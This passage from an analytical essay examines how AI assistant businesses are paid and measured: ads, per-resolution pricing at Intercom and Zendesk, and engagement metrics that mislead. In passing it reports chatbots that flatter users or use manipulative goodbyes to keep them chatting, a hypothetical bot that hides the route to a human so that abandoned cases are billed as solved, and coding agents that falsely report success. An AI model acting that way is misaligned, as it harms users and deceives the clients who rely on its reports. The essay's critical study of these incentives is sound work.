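Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over its advertising strategy, criticises both positions. In an essay for the *New York Times*, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*, Hitzig expects the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but fears that later ones won't, because the company is building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent, since it promised users control over their data and votes on policy, and later dropped the votes. Hitzig also cites reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, and suggests it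 probably does so by making the model more flattering. The essay offers no direct evidence for the claim about flattery.

But Hitzig doesn't think subscriptions are the answer either, since the top plans for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. One of the essay's proposals is to fund free access with a surcharge on what businesses pay for AI, much as American telecoms companies pay into a fund for rural phone lines. Another is to keep the ads but give an independent board binding authority over how the company uses conversations to target them. The surcharge would do more to reduce the financial reward for return visits, because a free user who sees no ads brings in no extra money by coming back.

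Users might not leave a company that breaks its promises. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* cites a Forrester survey in which 83% of people said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads. The article also points out that OpenAI's statement about engagement isn't binding. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* calls for regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who shape the model's behaviour. To be useful here, an audit would have to cover the criteria the company uses in its A/B tests, because an assistant can become harder to leave even if no advertiser influences its answers.

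### Paying per solved case

Companies charge by the solved problem most clearly in customer service. Intercom charges this way for its customer service bot, Fin. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, the company argues that Fin's value lies in the outcome, and that charging for each human agent's account would hurt its revenue because a good enough bot might let a client cut its human agents from 1,000 to 200.

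What per-resolution pricing rewards depends on how the contract defines "solved". According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges a client $0.99 when the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, or leaves after the answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution". For clients who use other companies' helpdesk software, Fin's pricing page sets the wait at 24 hours without a reply.

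Intercom acknowledges that the client pays when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. Intercom refunds the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but the charge presumably stands if the customer gives up and phones instead. According to Sher's page, Intercom also counts a case as resolved when the customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect some details first, and the customer stops replying.

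*Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a client's post on Intercom's own forum, reviews 40 cases from four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 (40%) as resolved by Fin, but the client judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of those, which leaves seven, or 17.5% (the post says 12.5%). If Intercom billed all 16, each problem that Fin solved cost $2.26 instead of $0.99. The sample is small and was judged by an unhappy client, so it doesn't establish Fin's usual error rate. In reply, Intercom admitted that it had wrongly told clients at an event that they wouldn't pay when a member of staff answered after Fin. The charge depends on whether the customer asks for more help.

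Zendesk, a rival, adds a check by a language model, which reads the conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up and decides whether the bot dealt with the request satisfactorily. Zendesk charges the client for requests that pass, which it counts as "verified" resolutions, but not for the rest, which it counts as merely "contained". Zendesk had already introduced pricing by automated resolution in August 2024, with an AI check on whether the bot's response was relevant. But TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* presented the newer scheme in May 2026 as a turning point, because Zendesk itself bears the cost of the bot's failures.

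Zendesk began counting more cases as resolved in its reports while it was tightening the criteria for what it bills. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, the resolution rate shown to clients has included contained cases since 18 May 2026. With that change, the rate for a bot with 500 verified and 200 contained cases out of 1,000 would have risen from 50% to 70% without the bot solving any more cases. A manager who judges the bot by that rate is again counting customers who go silent as successes.

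In the earlier customer service example, checking the silent cases can change which bot earns more. If silence counts as a solution, the honest bot earns $594 for 600 solved cases at 99 cents each, while the bot that hides the way to reach a person earns $792 for 500 solved cases and 300 customers who gave up. If a model checks the silent cases and recognises every real solution, it must also catch more than 200 of the 300 failures before the honest bot earns more. A model that reads only the text could easily fall short of that, because it can't see whether the refund arrived. Zendesk also runs the model that determines what Zendesk may charge for, so a client would be wise to phone a few of the customers who went silent.

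Even a perfect check would not solve the teacher's problem. A bot that shows a customer how to stop a fault from recurring earns its vendor 99 cents once, while a bot that patches the same fault every month earns $11.88 a year. The client has good reason to prefer the first bot, and can notice the difference by counting how often the same customers return with the same fault.

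## Reading the measures together when they disagree

A client who counts how often the same customers return with the same fault is using one measure to check another. A company can do the same with its own records, and the second measure often rules out some explanations of the first. If someone pays for an assistant but hardly opens it, for example, compulsion can't explain the payment, though it could explain long sessions.

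Two measures together usually leave more than one possible explanation. For each of five common combinations, the table lists the remaining explanations and one further observation that would help decide between them.

| What the company sees | Explanations that remain | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Short sessions, frequent returns | Quick answers to new problems; failed answers; habit | Does the return bring a new problem? |
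| Long sessions, high cancellation | A large job, now finished; repeated failure; chats that are hard to leave | What happens after a goodbye? |
| High completion, falling returns | Users learned or ran out of problems; a rival won them over; the completions were false | How do users rate the answer a week later? |
| Rising use, unchanged completion | More attempts per problem; chats users enjoy; chats they wish they could cut | Do users exceed limits they set themselves? |
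| Payment, little use | Rare but valuable help; a forgotten subscription; good intentions | How do users manage during a random break in access? |

### Short sessions with frequent returns

People who leave after three minutes and come back the next day aren't being kept in long conversations, but they may be retrying something that failed or checking in out of habit. The company therefore needs to know whether they bring a new problem.

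*SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into checks that software can run, uses a language model to check whether a user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times in a conversation. Rephrasing the request or reporting that the suggested fix didn't work counts as raising it again, but asking a distinct question or adding a requirement that changes what the user wants does not. A company could apply the same rules to a month of visits if the model could see the earlier conversations.

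This won't catch failures the user hasn't noticed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. People who asked for an image could see that they hadn't got one, and didn't ask again. But people who asked a model to read a web page it couldn't open might get no clear sign of failure and try again in many conversations. The paper points out that a made-up answer gives users more reason to return, while other users leave and disappear from the log. Each new link would look like a new problem, so the company would also have to check some of the answers.

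An assistant's style can also change session length. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. That could shorten sessions even if the advice were no better.

### Long sessions with high cancellation

De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but lose many of their users over time.

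A user's goodbye separates the time they chose to spend from the time they spent trying to leave. More than half of the most engaged conversations in the logs De Freitas and colleagues studied included a goodbye. If sessions continue after the goodbye and users keep repeating that they want to leave, the assistant is keeping them from leaving. If sessions end promptly, their length must come from what happened earlier, and the last exchange before the goodbye may show whether the user had finished the task or given up.

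The company should also check how much time the goodbye accounts for. The hint that kept Jessie's users longest added only 82 seconds, which is too little to explain why sessions last 40 minutes.

People's replies after saying goodbye may help explain the cancellations. Among those who kept writing after the chatbot hinted at one more thing, all expressed curiosity and only 4% reacted negatively. Among those who kept writing after it described grabbing them by the arm, 13% expressed curiosity and 33% reacted negatively. In the separate experiment, people who read the arm-grabbing reply were also more inclined to criticise the app to others (67 out of 100, against 35 for a neutral farewell). Angry replies after a goodbye would therefore suggest that the chatbot's behaviour contributed to cancellations, although these experiments measured only what people said they would do.

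### High completion with falling returns

This is what the teacher's success would look like, but a company shouldn't conclude too soon that it has succeeded. Its completion figures may include people who gave up without saying so, or a rival may have released a better assistant.

A later rating can expose tasks that were wrongly counted as complete. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. For example, someone who asks where to go on holiday rates the answer straight away. When the extension detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation by email, it asks whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now change their rating.

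Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time. Ratings of trust and relevance changed the most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed these changes to checking other sources or looking at their options again, rather than to the passing of time. The study shows that the method is workable, but it doesn't establish how often people change their minds, because the sample was so small and the result for trust was only just significant (p = 0.045).

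A week is only a rule of thumb, since some results take longer to appear than others. When the company can detect the relevant event, it is better to ask after that event, as the extension does.

If the later ratings are still high, the tasks were probably completed, but the users may have learned the skill or moved to a rival. The company can use the same survey to ask what they did the last time they had a similar problem. It should pay a random sample to answer, because people who have left have little other reason to reply.

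### Rising use with unchanged completion

If usage rises because people are bringing more problems to a good assistant, the number of solved problems should rise too. If it doesn't, people may need more attempts per problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studied what users wrote when coding agents had misreported their work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of 849 messages, compared with 18% of 849 messages in a comparison sample. One user had rebuilt and retested the program and found it "broken still". Each false report of success can lead to several more messages like this.

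Transcripts can reveal these failures fairly well. It is harder to tell whether people enjoy the remaining extra use or wish they could cut it, and frequency of use isn't enough to tell. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) notes that clinical definitions of addiction emphasise impaired control and failed attempts to cut down, and cites a warning against treating frequent use as a problem without such signs.

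A company could therefore ask users how much they want to use the assistant next month, then check whether they exceed that amount. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes the kind of user this would identify. Many teenagers wrote that they struggled to stay away from Character.AI even when they knew they used it too much, and 11% of the accounts included a request for advice on quitting. People who post about such problems aren't typical users, so this doesn't show how common the experience is.

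If the company wants to count how often people break a usage limit, the limit has to be easy to break. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on tools for self-control, points out that Apple's Screen Time lets users easily ignore their limits. This makes Screen Time weak as a restraint, but suitable for counting how often people break their limits. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people usually couldn't override their limits immediately, so the experiment measured how much the limits reduced use instead.

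Repeatedly breaking a limit is stronger evidence than keeping to one. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so some will set limits that are too generous. A single overrun is weak evidence, since an unexpected deadline may have caused it.

### Payment with little use

Someone who pays $20 a month and opens the assistant twice a year may have forgotten the subscription, may keep meaning to use it, or may be getting good value from it. If each visit saves $500 in legal fees, the user saves $1,000 a year with a subscription that costs $240.

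To find out, the company could suspend access for a random group of these subscribers, refund them and see how they manage compared with the rest. Those who had forgotten the subscription wouldn't notice, while those who rely on it occasionally would have to find another solution, and the company could ask them how difficult that was. It should let people end the break whenever they like, because someone may need help urgently and because ending the break early is informative.

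The break would have to be long. Someone who needs the assistant once every 60 days on average, at random times, has only about a 21% chance of needing it during a two-week break.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day before the study. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

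Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw people in person more often. In written answers, 7.7% described turning to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Time spent working did not detectably differ, but the researchers didn't measure how much work people got done, so some may have achieved less in the same hours.

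How long people used AI each day did not predict how much the break affected their loneliness, but the effect was larger for people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer. A company could therefore miss social harms if it looked for them only among the people who spend the most time using AI.

The study probably left out the people who would have missed AI most, because participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. About a quarter of users would refuse that amount, according to the curve fitted to the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Drop-out was also uneven, as 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the 14-day group missed the survey at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the uneven drop-out.

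Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the other group did, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. A company should therefore check usage records before concluding from a survey that a break has changed people's habits.

### When every measure rises

Agreement between the measures isn't proof of quality either. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sports Agent*, describe an assistant from Alibaba that answers questions about sport for users in mainland China. They compared 30 days of use in July 2026 with 30 days in October, after a major upgrade:

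| Measure | October relative to July |
|---|---|
| Questions per user | 1.36 times |
| Share of users with at least three sessions | 2.26 times |
| Share of users active on at least three days | 2.27 times |
| Day-7 retention | 2.39 times |
| Share of sessions with at least three questions | 1.50 times |

Any of the four invented assistants could raise visits, retention and session length together. If the prolonger replaced the fast solver, visits would double, day-7 retention would rise from about 33% to 67%, and the extra chat would lengthen sessions. The slow solver would also raise all three, because its user has to ask again and come back. The teacher would do the same during the months of lessons. The fast solver could do it if people trusted it enough to bring more problems and ask follow-up questions.

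Separate evidence indicates that the upgrade improved the answers. On 500 test questions, the factual score, as judged by a language model, rose from 75.8 to 86.3 out of 100, and the average wait fell from 26.4 seconds to 15.5. The average answer also grew from 241 characters to 622. Chen and colleagues treat this as a sign of richer answers, but the extra length could also be padding. None of these figures measures whether users found out what they wanted to know.

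Comparing July with October also doesn't control for the sporting calendar. Schedules, predictions and game analysis accounted for 8.0% of questions in the offseason and 20.4% in the regular season. A fan who asks about tonight's game has a reason to return tomorrow, whichever version is running. The product had launched only in June, so July's users probably included many people who were just trying it out. Many of them may have left by October, which would raise the averages even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

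Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences solely to the upgrade. They also withhold the underlying figures, so day-7 retention could have gone from 2% to 4.8% or from 20% to 48%. If they had kept a random group of October's users on the old version, they could have ruled out the season and the age of the product as explanations. They would still have needed to check whether the extra visits brought new questions.

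### Longer sessions and faster returns

A strong correlation between two measures doesn't show that raising one will raise the other. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied Pinterest, where people browse and save images. They split sessions into longer and shorter ones at nine thresholds, from 2 to 38 minutes, and at every threshold people came back sooner after the longer sessions. The median difference was about 2.2 hours at the 5-minute threshold and 2.7 hours at the 20-minute one.

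Keen users could produce this result simply by having more long sessions and returning sooner than casual users. Suppose keen users always return after 10 hours and casual users after 15, however long their sessions were. Each group has 100 sessions, of which 60 of the keen users' and 20 of the casual users' are long. The average time to return is then 11.3 hours after a long session and 13.3 after a short one. Long sessions appear to bring people back about two hours sooner, even though session length has no effect on when anyone returns. Changes in one person's needs can produce the same pattern. Planning a wedding, for example, may make someone's sessions both longer and more frequent.

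Wang and colleagues call the result "observational rather than causal", although they put it in a chain that leads from deeper actions to longer sessions to retention. Their findings on image clicks show why caution is needed. By one method, clicks on images predicted that people would become more active. When the researchers adjusted for how many images each person had seen and compared the result with that person's own recent habits, clicks predicted that people would become less active. They didn't report the same check for session length.

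Pinterest's A/B tests are better evidence, but they varied the recommendations, not the length of sessions. When Pinterest favoured images that led people to download or take screenshots of further images, time in the app rose by 0.10% and weekly users by 0.1%. Better recommendations could have caused both increases without the extra time in the app causing the rise in weekly users.

An improvement in the overall figures can also hide harm to some users. In another test, Pinterest penalised images that people opened and closed again within a second. The overall figures for its home feed improved, but over a longer period, engagement and retention fell among users outside its core group. Pinterest fixed this by using a half-second limit for those users.

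Even proof that longer sessions bring people back would not show that the visits were worthwhile. Pinterest counts a session as "successful" if it includes at least one action such as a search, a save or a click. Under an equivalent rule, almost every chatbot session would count as successful, because the user has to type something.

### Less use now, more visits later

Use can also reduce later use. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) model a person whose interest in a recommendation service falls with use and recovers with rest. In the model, heavy use eventually depletes interest, and visits then drop sharply until interest recovers. Biologists use the same equations for predators and prey, with visits here as the predators and interest as the prey.

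Let λ be the rate of visits, z the person's interest (from 0 to 1), and p the share of visits on which the service suggests a break instead of showing content. Then:

dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here α is how fast the visiting habit fades, β is how strongly good content reinforces it, γ is how fast interest recovers and δ is how fast content uses it up. Over time, the rate of visits settles at:

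λ* = (γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × [1 − (α/β) × 1/(1 − p)]

or at zero if that is negative. Breaks increase visits only if β is more than twice α, that is, for people whom the content draws in strongly. For everyone else, they reduce visits. The best share of breaks for a company that wants visits is 1 − 2α/β.

For example, suppose β is four times α, and γ/δ is 10 visits a week:

| Share of visits that meet a suggested break | Visits per week | Visits with content per week |
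|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 1.7 |

If half of all visits include a suggested break, the person visits a third more often but sees a third less content, according to the equations, which count every visit, with or without a break. Return visits and consumption can therefore move in opposite directions, and a company that tracked only one of them would misjudge the breaks' effect.

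Saig and Rosenfeld tested the idea on simulated users built from real film ratings, and their method increased engagement by 6%. The simulated users followed a version of the model's own rules, so the test doesn't show that real people do. An assistant's users may also behave differently, because their need for help with a tax return doesn't fade the way their interest in films might.

The model is consistent with the Pinterest result, because keen users can have longer sessions and return sooner than casual ones even if each keen user tires after a heavy week. But it implies that a short A/B test could record the rise in visits and miss the later collapse.

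A company could also suggest breaks purely to get more visits. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a reminder that asks people who have chatted for a while whether it is a good time for a break. If people return more often after seeing it, they may be using ChatGPT in a healthier way, or they may only be rested enough to resume a habit they would rather give up.
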